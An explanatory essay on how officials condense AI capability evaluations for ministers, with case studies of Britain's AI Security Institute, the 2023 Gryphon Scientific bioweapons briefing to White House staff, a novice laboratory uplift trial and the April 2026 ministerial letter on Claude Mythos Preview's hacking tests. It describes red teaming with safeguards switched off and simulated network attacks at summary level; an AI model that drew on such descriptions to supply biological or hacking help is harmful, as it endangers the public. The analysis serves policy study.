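# How officials who summarise AI evaluations influence government AI policy

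## How a test result reaches a minister

Several governments now test frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, to find out what they can do. Ministers and presidents draw on the findings when they decide whether to regulate AI companies, warn the public or do nothing. Few of them read the test reports. Instead, officials, advisers, contractors and company representatives summarise the results for them in a page or two, or aloud in a meeting. These intermediaries choose which results to mention, how to word them and which caveats (stated limits on what a test shows) to keep. Their choices could have a large effect on AI policy or almost none. There is little evidence either way because governments keep most briefings secret.

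### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, often in a risky area such as hacking or biology. The British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, about a year after it started. The cheapest method is automated. Staff put a bank of questions to the model, and a second model marks the answers against a scheme that human experts wrote. In an agent evaluation, the model gets software tools and a task with many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it has to find a hidden item in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. Uplift studies are the slowest method, and compare how well people do a task with the AI and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

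Automated tests take a few days to run, or a week or two including the time staff spend checking and writing up the results. The most thorough tests take several weeks, so when a company is about to release a model, a minister may want an answer before those tests have finished.

A score also means little unless the reader knows how the testers got it. Testers need a baseline, such as a human expert or an earlier model. Better prompts, extra tools or additional training can raise a score, so testers who make little use of them will understate what a determined criminal could get from the same model. Testers who tune their set-up on the same tasks they later score will overstate it. The AI Safety Institute warned against making strong claims from automated tests alone, and its staff thought the science too young to certify any system as safe. Anyone summarising a result for a minister has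 to decide whether and how to include warnings like these.

### The two institutes

The British government announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the science department, according to its website. A New York Times profile from spring 2026, carried by The Indian Express, reported that it had roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government funding. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer that it had tested more than 30 models by late April. He also described its job as building an evidence base to inform government decisions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

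The AI Safety Institute (AISI) has modest powers. Ministers decided from the start that it would not be a regulator. Under the plan in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI would not declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release one, but would share its findings, where appropriate, with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public. In practice, a lot of its research goes only to certain government agencies and companies, as a profile in The Indian Express noted, and companies do not tell it how they train their models.

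The American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that sets measurement standards. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* attributes the move away from "safety" to a wider change of approach. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It evaluates models for safety and capabilities and takes part in the administration's scheme for testing models before general release. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping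 point*.

Neither AISI nor CAISI licenses models, so a worrying test result from either institute changes policy only if someone with the authority to act hears about it and decides to do so.

### From test runs to a public statement

Suppose testers build a simulated company network and ask a model to break in and copy a protected file. They have switched off the model's safeguards, and nobody is defending the network. The model gets the file in three of ten runs, compared with one for last year's model.

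The test result starts as ten long logs of commands and replies, which hardly anyone outside the testing team will open. Even at this stage, someone has to decide, for example, whether a run that crashed on the last step counts as a failure.

In the technical report, the testers describe the set-up and reduce the logs to a score of three out of ten. A careful team would add that ten runs can prove little, because a standard 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten spans about 11% to 60%, and the difference between three successes and one could easily be luck.

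The institute then writes its own summary for readers who want the finding without the method. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* reduces a large body of tests on software work to two figures: models can now complete hour-long tasks more than 40% of the time, against less than 5% in late 2023. AISI tries to settle the form of such claims early. Its testers draft the report, including the headline statements they expect to make, before they get access to a model. This makes it harder to go looking for a striking claim once the results are in, but it also means that part of the framing (the wording, comparison or example used to present a result) is chosen before the result is known.

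A policy official then writes a short briefing for the decision maker, the office holder with authority to choose the policy. *Working with Ministers* (Jary and Bryant-Smith, 2015), a handbook for British civil servants, defines briefing as selecting and presenting information so that someone can grasp a subject quickly without researching it. In Britain, a paper that asks for a decision is called a submission. Our ten runs might get one sentence in the submission, under "Background", followed by a proposal to check the defences of hospital networks.

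The submission goes to the private office, the small team of civil servants who organise a minister's working life. Private secretaries decide what goes into the red box of evening reading, and in what order. According to Jary and Bryant-Smith, a senior minister's box on a typical night may hold 15 submissions, 20 briefings, 25 letters to sign and 110 press cuttings, among other things. Private secretaries routinely attach a note summarising a submission's main points, so a busy minister may first read the result in a summary of a summary. They are also tempted to redraft the submission itself, which Jary and Bryant-Smith call dangerous when the changes are more than cosmetic, because private secretaries know the minister better than the policy officials do but know the subject much less well. Special advisers, the minister's political appointees, can also comment on the submission, but their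 code of conduct forbids them to suppress or replace the officials' advice.

In Washington the result goes from CAISI through the Commerce Department to White House staff. In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. This would eliminate at least one retelling of the result.

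After the decision, officials usually draft the public statement as well. Their task is now to present the government's policy in a good light while sticking to the facts.

Outsiders can rarely compare what is said at one stage of this chain with what is said at the next, but they could on 30 November 2026. The day before, AISI's directors had sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter, published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It gave their judgement about where AI was heading, not the result of any one test. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs, and the longest extracts are in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. Burnham read that caveat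 out in full. In the press release, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, his staff kept some softer hedges ("it looks like", "could") but left out "highly uncertain", and quoted Burnham saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Within about a day of the letter, the caveat had also been weakened in the Associated Press story that WSOC-TV ran, which said the institute "believes, though is not certain".

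### What a summary can change

There are six changes to look for when comparing a summary with its source. The examples below all come from the invented break-in test.

| Change | What the summariser does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting results | Passes on some findings and leaves out others | The testers also found no progress in biology; the briefing covers hacking only. |
| Dropping a caveat | Leaves out a stated limit | "The model broke into a company network", with no mention that the network was undefended. |
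| Widening the claim | Moves from the test to the world | "AI can now break into company networks." |
| Rounding | Swaps a figure for a looser one | Three runs in ten become "about a third". |
| Choosing the comparison | Picks the yardstick | "Three times as successful as last year's model", where "fails more often than not" is equally true. |
| Adding a recommendation | Attaches an action to the finding | "Ministers should order a review of hospital networks." |

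Only the widened claim goes beyond what the testers found; the rest could all appear in an honest paper. They can also make a danger look smaller. For example, an official who wants to avoid trouble can write that the model failed in seven of ten runs, or leave out that a more patient tester might have got a higher score.

Two of the six, selecting and recommending, are part of an official's job. An official who selected nothing would be forwarding the report, and a submission without a recommendation would be incomplete. Jary and Bryant-Smith advise officials to do both fairly, keeping fact apart from opinion and making sure that the overall case does not mislead. A submission should set out the top three or four options, always including doing nothing, with the weaknesses of the option the official prefers and the strengths of those they would reject. Officials are not there to sell an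 option, and they should tell ministers what they need to know, even when it is unwelcome.

The paper suggests deciding what to leave out by sorting information into musts, shoulds and coulds. The musts are the few things you would say if you had two minutes. Coulds are nice to know, and a brief for a minister should never include them. This is sensible advice for a tired reader, but the drafter still has to judge what belongs in each group. That nobody was defending the network is surely a must. The wide margin of error on ten runs looks like a technical detail that a good drafter would cut, but without it a minister has no way of knowing that "three times as successful" may be due to chance.

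They also advise the drafter to imagine a sceptical minister who keeps saying "Says who?" and "So what?" Answering the first question sends the official back to the evidence. Answering the second can lead away from it, because the official needs a concrete conclusion and the quickest way to reach one is to write about hospitals instead of a simulated network. Someone has to take that step, since a minister can do nothing about a simulation. But the test result isn't enough to justify it without a separate argument about how real attackers behave and how real networks are defended.

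### How much power this gives the intermediary

Officials who summarise AI evaluations may influence policy a great deal, because ministers cannot check what they are told. British ministers seldom get a job because they know the subject, and Jary and Bryant-Smith say they are not meant to be experts. They compare a minister to a lay magistrate, who brings common sense while the clerk of the court brings knowledge of the law. They also advise officials who brief in person to raise whatever they think is important, because the minister may not know enough to recognise it unaided. AI testing is an extreme case, because almost no minister has read the log of an agent evaluation, whereas a transport minister has at least used the roads. Where AISI has kept the work private, outside experts can't offer a second opinion either.

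The opposite view is that the intermediary has little power, since politicians decide which evidence they want. Ministers regularly take advice from political colleagues, think-tanks, interest groups and journalists as well as officials. They can also change the adviser's brief, as the Trump administration did when it took "safety" out of CAISI's name. In September 2026 Donald Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Two months later Burnham was calling for international guardrails. Both men had a government testing body to call on, but they reached very different positions. This is limited evidence, because outsiders don't know what CAISI's staff had told the White House or whether it resembled AISI's letter. Still, it is hard to believe that the two men would have exchanged positions if each had received the other's briefing.

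A result's influence on a minister may also depend on who delivers it and when. In spring 2026 Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and an adviser on AI to Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister. Someone in that position can explain a result directly to the head of government, without a policy official or private secretary rewording it. Timing can matter just as much. AISI's November letter arrived days after a cyber attack, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham also told MPs it was "unbelievable" how fast AI had risen as an issue since July, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The same four-page letter might have been ignored in a week without a cyber attack.

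These views are partly compatible. A minister may choose the direction on political grounds and leave the size, timing and target of a measure to whoever writes the submission. An intermediary could then have no influence on whether a government worries about AI but a large influence on what it does next. However, the views lead to different predictions. If intermediaries have influence because ministers can't check their summaries, rewording a summary while the evidence stays the same should change decisions. If politics determines decisions, rewording should have no effect. If the channel and timing are decisive, the same summary should affect decisions only in some weeks.

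### How to tell whether a summary mattered

Those predictions are hard to test. Submissions and cover notes seldom become public while the policy is still live, and what people say in meetings may go unrecorded. The briefings that governments do publish are unlikely to be typical. No 10, for example, published AISI's letter on the afternoon that Burnham was using it to make a public case.

Even with a complete file, it would be hard to tell whether a briefing influenced a decision, because nobody can observe what the minister would have decided without it. The measure of influence also depends on what the minister would have had instead. This could be the full technical report, a more cautious summary of the same results, or only the press cuttings.

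A minister's expected view can also influence the briefing. Jary and Bryant-Smith advise officials to ring the private office before they start writing and ask whether it has a sense of what the minister thinks. This is courteous and saves time, but it also means that a briefing and a decision may match because the official guessed what the minister would decide.

The letter from AISI certainly gave Burnham words to use, but it is impossible to tell from the published record whether it gave him the policy. On Saturday 28 November he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed both on how worried they were. The letter is dated the Sunday. On the Monday he announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The attack on the pensions department had come the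 week before. Some of the money in the same press release, £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, was already in the Budget. Speaking to MPs, Burnham himself credited Narayan with raising everyone's understanding of the issues far above where it had been a few months earlier.

The strongest evidence that a summary influenced a minister comes from documents that can be compared. Comparing drafts shows which caveat was lost and at what stage, though not whether anyone would have cared about it. Timing can rule out influence, since a briefing written after a decision can't have caused it. If a minister changes course the day after reading a briefing, that suggests the briefing had an effect, but the evidence is weaker when the same news was available elsewhere. For example, AISI published its April 2026 results on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking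 skills, six days after the company announced the model. By then, ministers could have heard about it from many other sources.

Participants' own accounts are the only evidence of what happened in some meetings. These accounts may overstate the influence of expert advice, because ministers gain by seeming to follow the experts and advisers like to think they were heard. An account is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet.

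Experiments come closest to showing whether a different summary would have changed a decision. Researchers can randomly assign different summaries of the same evidence to similar groups of civil servants or politicians, then see whether their choices differ. Any difference between the groups must come from the summaries or from luck, and statisticians can estimate how much difference luck alone would produce. But these experiments are hard to make realistic, because a politician's survey answers have no consequences and no private office will choose the Prime Minister's briefings at random.

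## The 2023 White House briefing on AI and biological weapons

In April 2023 the biochemist Rocco Casagrande carried a box of a dozen test tubes into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, where many White House staff work. The tubes held synthetic DNA, which companies make to order for researchers. Casagrande told officials there that an AI chatbot had helped him work out what to put in the tubes. The contents might have started a pandemic if they had been assembled correctly.

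Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, headed the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Anthropic had hired Gryphon to test how much its chatbot, Claude, could help someone make a biological weapon, so the officials heard about the tests from an Anthropic contractor. A company's warning about its own product is more credible because it is partly against the company's interest. But Anthropic also wanted the government to fund and require this kind of testing, and a biosecurity consultancy benefits when governments worry about biological threats.

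The story came out 16 months later, in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) and a companion podcast, Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024). The reporter, Riley Griffin, had spoken to several people who attended the meeting. The podcast doesn't name them, so it is unclear how senior they were or whether any later worked on President Biden's AI policy. Casagrande called the box a stunt.

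### What the testers had measured

Gryphon began the work in February 2023, so the officials could have heard about only the first two months or so. The *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum and dated that December, is the fullest public account of the tests. Gryphon's staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of a biological attack, from choosing an agent to using it. They put each question to the models at least ten times, because a chatbot's answer can vary each time. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some of the critical ones nearly always.

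Gryphon and the developers then tested how fast the models were improving. They asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions that simulated the models from several months or a year earlier, and the older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study done a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and that models that could truly help an attacker might exist a year later.

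Anthropic made the same distinction between present and future risk. According to its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023), the extra help a chatbot gave an attacker was "likely small today" but growing fast, and could become a real danger in two to three years. The day before, the company's chief executive had told senators that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably" (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023)).

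All three accounts leave out the questions, answers and scores because they might help an attacker. Amodei offered a more detailed private briefing to any senator who wanted one. This secrecy is hard to object to, but it means outsiders can't tell how serious the models' errors were or how many questions counted as critical. It may also have made the box of test tubes more important, because officials could describe the box to a reporter without revealing anything dangerous.

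The tests also had no comparison with a search engine. In July, Anthropic listed such a comparison as an experiment it still wanted to run. By December, Gryphon had helped the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with a small experiment of this kind, in which teams planned an attack on paper. The teams with a chatbot did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but not on the science. Casagrande called the results preliminary because there were few teams, and said the lack of any large experiment was a major shortcoming of the work so far.

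### The October 2023 executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of October, six months after the briefing. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the order's biological provisions soon afterwards. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to report to him on how AI could add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and told the Defense Department to commission a National Academies study of AI and biological risk. Companies had to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the threshold was lower for models trained on biological data.

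The provision that affected laboratories most directly concerned synthetic DNA. It required the White House science office to write a framework for screening orders by checking both the DNA sequence and the customer. Federally funded researchers would then have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the framework.

Griffin told the podcast that, according to her reporting, the first briefings were "the beginning point of a massive undertaking by government" on biological risk. Her sources had attended the briefings, which gives their accounts considerable weight, but they were recalling them a year or more later. Amodei had told the Senate in July that all the officials Anthropic had briefed found its results disquieting, but he was describing the effect of his own company's message. Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser who now advises Anthropic, said in an interview reported by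 AlterNet that the administration was "very alert" to the issue, and pointed to the long section on biology in the order.

Much of this was under way before the briefing. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had raised similar concerns with the Senate on 8 March, and the pandemic had already drawn Washington's attention to biological threats. CSET noted that biosecurity experts, including a federal advisory board, had been recommending mandatory DNA screening for nearly two decades. The health department had issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, and most suppliers already screened orders as members of an industry consortium. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins University attributes the policy's momentum to national security concerns in both parties, industry support for binding rules and a series of biosecurity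 incidents.

So the briefing can't have supplied the idea. At most it helped to get an old proposal into the order on AI, where CSET thought readers might be surprised to find it. Casagrande's team had found that chatbots could suggest DNA suppliers likely to ask fewer questions. The proposal fit that finding, but this is weak evidence that the briefing influenced the order, because experts had been pressing for the same measure for years. The order also did little about the attacker in Casagrande's scenario, since a condition on federal research grants doesn't bind a terrorist who buys DNA with private money. CSET pointed out that closing this gap would take legislation.

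President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He renewed its funding condition that May in an order on biological research, and the administration's AI Action Plan included it again with a call for real enforcement, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The science office had 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. After more than 400 days, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to ask whether it had done so. There is now a new policy, which again covers only federally funded science (NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

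In the meantime, the White House had lost many of the people who would handle such a briefing today. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House removed the entire staff of its pandemic preparedness office, which it revived only when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026, and closed the National Security Council's health security unit. The screening condition survived these cuts, which suggests that support for it never depended on one memorable meeting.

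### What the test tubes could and could not show

The officials needed no technical background to understand the test tubes. Someone had asked a chatbot for advice, obtained the DNA and brought it into one of the most secure office buildings in the country. If the officials had instead seen a table of how often a model answered specialist questions correctly, few of them would have known whether the scores were alarming. The demonstration also linked chatbots to the trade in synthetic DNA, which could easily have been covered in a separate briefing.

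The test tubes could not show how often the AI's answers were wrong. Gryphon repeated its questions because the answers varied, and the tubes showed only what an expert had produced from the good ones. Casagrande's team had advanced degrees and decades of experience in biosecurity, but a beginner who got several different answers might not have known which to believe. There was also no control group, and the tubes would have looked the same if Casagrande had chosen the same DNA from published papers.

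Above all, the demonstration stopped before the laboratory work. In Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, argued that an AI model can't replicate the practical skill people gain by working in a laboratory. She said this skill matters a great deal in biology because the raw material is so fragile. Casagrande replied that the models were developing extremely fast and were "a lot more capable" at science than he had expected. That is a good reason to worry about the knowledge the next model will offer, but it doesn't answer her point about practical skill.

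The demonstration was a selection of results, as every briefing is, and these limits don't make it dishonest. Casagrande may well have explained them all aloud. Later retellings made the claim stronger. The podcast's host described dangerous information as having "slipped through AI safeguards", although Anthropic had given the testers a version of Claude without the monitoring and enforcement tools that the public version had. Two years after the briefing, Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism* described the DNA as "easily available chemical ingredients" and treated the demonstration as confirmation that anyone with an internet connection could conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction. In 2026, *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a long online essay, still opened with the box. The story is easy to remember and repeat, but whether such stories sway politicians more than figures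 do is a question for experiments.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Evidence on the missing step came almost three years after the briefing. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked on five tasks that together represented making a virus from its genetic sequence, with goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a chatbot.

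Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. A larger share of the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but chance could plausibly explain that gap too. Chatbot users struggled most with assembling DNA, because the chatbots often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

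The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a chatbot and 40% with one, but far fewer people succeeded, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that a chatbot made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbot users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. An official could therefore truthfully report either that chatbots made no significant difference or that people who had them got further at nearly every step, and a minister could get a very different impression of the trial from each summary.

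The trial weakens the strongest version of the 2023 account. Its chatbots were two years newer than the ones Gryphon first tested, and if they gave beginners only modest help in the laboratory, the early-2023 models probably gave them very little. But Anthropic had said in 2023 that the effect was small at the time. It was warning about models two to three years later, a period that began in July 2025, when the trial was already under way. The trial also did not test the step Casagrande had demonstrated, obtaining the materials, because the organisers supplied them. Officials in 2023 had no large trial to consult, and DNA screening is useful even against an attacker who does not use a chatbot.

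A null result from mid-2025 is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, since newer biology tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using chatbots. In June 2026 researchers and AI company executives wrote in an open letter, which Ossoff quoted, that there was "a real possibility" of the knowledge barriers to biological weapons meaningfully eroding. Richard Moulange, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, argued in a 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin that the field has worried too much about novices and too little about attackers with moderate skill and resources. The trial provides little evidence about such attackers, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

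## Britain's April 2026 letter to business on AI cyber attacks

On 15 April 2026 Liz Kendall, who ran the British government department that AISI belongs to, the science department, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, published an open letter warning business leaders about AI and hacking. They cited AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI had published its own account of two days earlier. Outsiders can compare the two texts, which nobody could do with the White House briefing on biological weapons.

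The ministers were intermediaries as well as decision makers. They presumably learned about the tests from officials, in unpublished briefings, and then summarised the results for company boards. Comparing AISI's published results with the ministers' letter shows what changed, but not whether an official or a minister changed it.

### What AISI tested

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that AISI ran. The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises in four grades of difficulty. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert grade, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged the score over five runs and let the model use up to 50 million tokens on each. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit restricts how much work it can do.

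A capture-the-flag exercise tests one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence across several machines. To test something closer to a real attack, AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

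Ten attempts per model is a small sample. If the two models were equally good and had three successes between them in twenty attempts, all three would go to Mythos Preview by chance about one time in ten. The gap in average steps is better evidence because it also includes the attempts that fell short. The scores could also be too low, since the model was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

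Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned readers not to conclude much from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-IT sections.

The main caveat was that neither range had active defenders or the usual defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The testers had also told it to attack and given it a way in. AISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

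AISI ended by advising organisations to install security updates, control who has access to what, configure their systems securely and keep thorough logs. It also recommended Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that certifies organisations with basic protections and is run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

### The two texts compared

*AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), a letter of just under a thousand words, covers the tests in part of one paragraph. Kendall and Jarvis had little time to write it. The same paragraph mentions an OpenAI announcement from "last night", so someone was still adding to the text within a day of publication.

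| AISI's evaluation, 13 April | The ministers' letter, 15 April | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is "a step up" from earlier models | It is "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models | Kept, in stronger words |
| 73% on expert tasks; 3 complete attacks in 10; 22 steps against 16 | No scores | Results left out |
| The model failed on the second range | Nothing | Result left out |
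| Nobody was defending the networks, so AISI could not be sure about well-defended systems | Nothing | Caveat dropped |
| The model attacked when testers told it to and gave it network access | AI models are becoming able to do work that used to need rare expertise | Claim widened |
| No growth rate | Capabilities double every 4 months, compared with 8 before | Figure added |
| AI could also greatly improve defences | Nothing | Point left out |
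| Do the basics and look at Cyber Essentials | Discuss cyber risk at board level, get Cyber Essentials, follow NCSC advice | Advice kept and extended |

All of AISI's scores disappeared. The only figures about AI in the letter are the doubling times, which were not in the evaluation.

The ministers' word "substantially" is fair for AISI's results on the ranges, where it reported "significant improvement". On capture-the-flag exercises it reported only "continued improvement", and Ofcom, the communications regulator, seems to have put more weight on that finding. Six days after the ministers' letter, Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, wrote on Ofcom's behalf to operators of essential services that AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting weaknesses than any it had assessed before. Black still called this a clear escalation and told operators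 to assess the risk and act on it. The ministers and Black therefore summarised the same blog post with nearly opposite adverbs and asked for much the same thing. This is weaker evidence that the adverb didn't matter than it would otherwise be, because Black was following the ministers, whose letter she cited.

The letter partly conveys the dropped caveat in different words. Kendall and Jarvis told boards that attackers go where defences are weakest, and that most successful attacks exploit simple problems such as outdated software. Readers could correctly infer which companies were in danger, but would not learn that AISI had no evidence about well-defended ones. Including the caveat would have supported the ministers' advice, because a board that thinks the new AI can get through any defences has less reason to pay for better ones.

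The advice was older than the model. In the UK government's *Ministerial letter on cyber security to leading UK companies* (October 2025), ministers asked the 350 largest companies on the London stock market to make cyber risk a priority for the board, sign up to the NCSC's free Early Warning service and require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials. All three requests are in the April letter, some in almost the same words. In October, ministers urged boards to use a code of practice "to ensure your organisation is sufficiently protected", a phrase repeated in the April letter. The April letter added some help for small businesses, a mention of insurance and a request that companies get Cyber Essentials certification themselves.

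So, as with DNA screening in 2023, the test result can't have been the source of the policy, but it could have given ministers a reason to repeat their advice to a much larger audience. They told readers that the steps to defend against AI-driven attacks were the same as those for ordinary ones.

### Four months or 4.7

Kendall and Jarvis wrote that, in the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) assessment, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every 8 months previously. At the time, the public could check only the eight-month figure, which AISI had reported in December 2025 for performance "in some areas". AISI staff put the doubling time at 4.7 months in February, but the institute did not publish its newer estimate until May, about a month after the letter, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

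That estimate is about time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI staff took a set of narrow hacking exercises, timed human experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then ran each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and worked out the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. They fitted an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models since late 2024. The doubling time is how long the curve takes to get from, say, 16 minutes to 32.

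If a time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 12/*d* in a year. Small differences in *d* therefore have a large effect:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in a year | A 16-minute horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate in November 2025 | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
| 5.0 months | Slow end of AISI's range | 5.3 times | 1 hour 24 minutes |
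| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate in February 2026 | 5.9 times | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| 4.1 months | Fast end of AISI's range | 7.6 times | 2 hours 2 minutes |
| 4 months | The ministers' letter | 8 times | 2 hours 8 minutes |

AISI got the range from 4.1 to 5.0 by refitting the curve with one model left out at a time. The range shows that the estimate doesn't depend on any single model, but it doesn't account for other kinds of uncertainty. For example, only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for those.

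The ministers' figure lies just outside the range and implies about 36% more growth in a year than AISI's estimate. The gap widens with time. After two years, the horizon would be 64 times as long at the ministers' rate and about 34 times as long at AISI's. But the error is small compared with AISI's revision of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which more than doubles the yearly growth, so a reader of the letter would still have been roughly right about how much AISI had revised its estimate.

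The public record does not show where the figure of 4 months came from. Ordinary rounding would have given 5. AISI described the new doubling time as around half the old one, and a drafter who heard that it had halved might well have written 4. AISI's staff may also have updated the estimate by April to include Mythos Preview, which was well above the earlier trend. In May, using data from METR, a research non-profit, they calculated a doubling time of exactly 4 months with Mythos Preview and 4.2 months without it. But METR's tasks are in software engineering, and nothing links that calculation to the letter.

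"Previously" is also a little misleading, because it suggests that AI had been improving at one speed and then sped up. AISI does think progress has accelerated, but its 4.7-month estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, most of which had passed when it made the 8-month estimate. The new estimate is therefore partly a revision of AISI's view of the same months.

The change of subject matters more than the rounding. AISI had measured narrow hacking tasks under fixed conditions, but the ministers wrote about the capabilities of frontier models. This is forgivable in the letter, because the previous sentence is about cyber capabilities and a careful reader would understand that the figure is too. Others soon repeated the figure without that context. The next day, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK,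 credited it to "AISI's latest report", though AISI had yet to publish the estimate. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* also presented it as AISI's view and left out the conditions.

Kendall took the figure furthest in a speech on 28 April at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think-tank, where she said that "AI model capabilities" in general were doubling every four months. If the trend continued, she said, by the end of 2027 AI would do in hours what takes software engineers weeks (Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). A time horizon can't show that AI would finish the work in hours, because it measures how long a person would need for a task and not how long the model takes. The rest is a reasonable extrapolation. Over twenty months, horizons would become 32 times as long if they doubled every four months,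 or about 19 times as long if they doubled every 4.7 months, and METR's data showed software skills growing at a similar pace. But when AISI published its estimate the following month, it called the curve an imperfect model and "not a future prediction". Kendall also used the figure to argue that Britain should back its own AI companies, though a test of hacking exercises has little bearing on that question.

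By 9 June the claim was accurate again, or nearly so. Kendall said in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* that "some model capabilities" were doubling every four months. AISI had by then published its estimate and the conditions, which may be why she added "some". The letter kept its original wording. The government updated the letter's web page on 22 April, but the change log lists only some guidance for the cover page.

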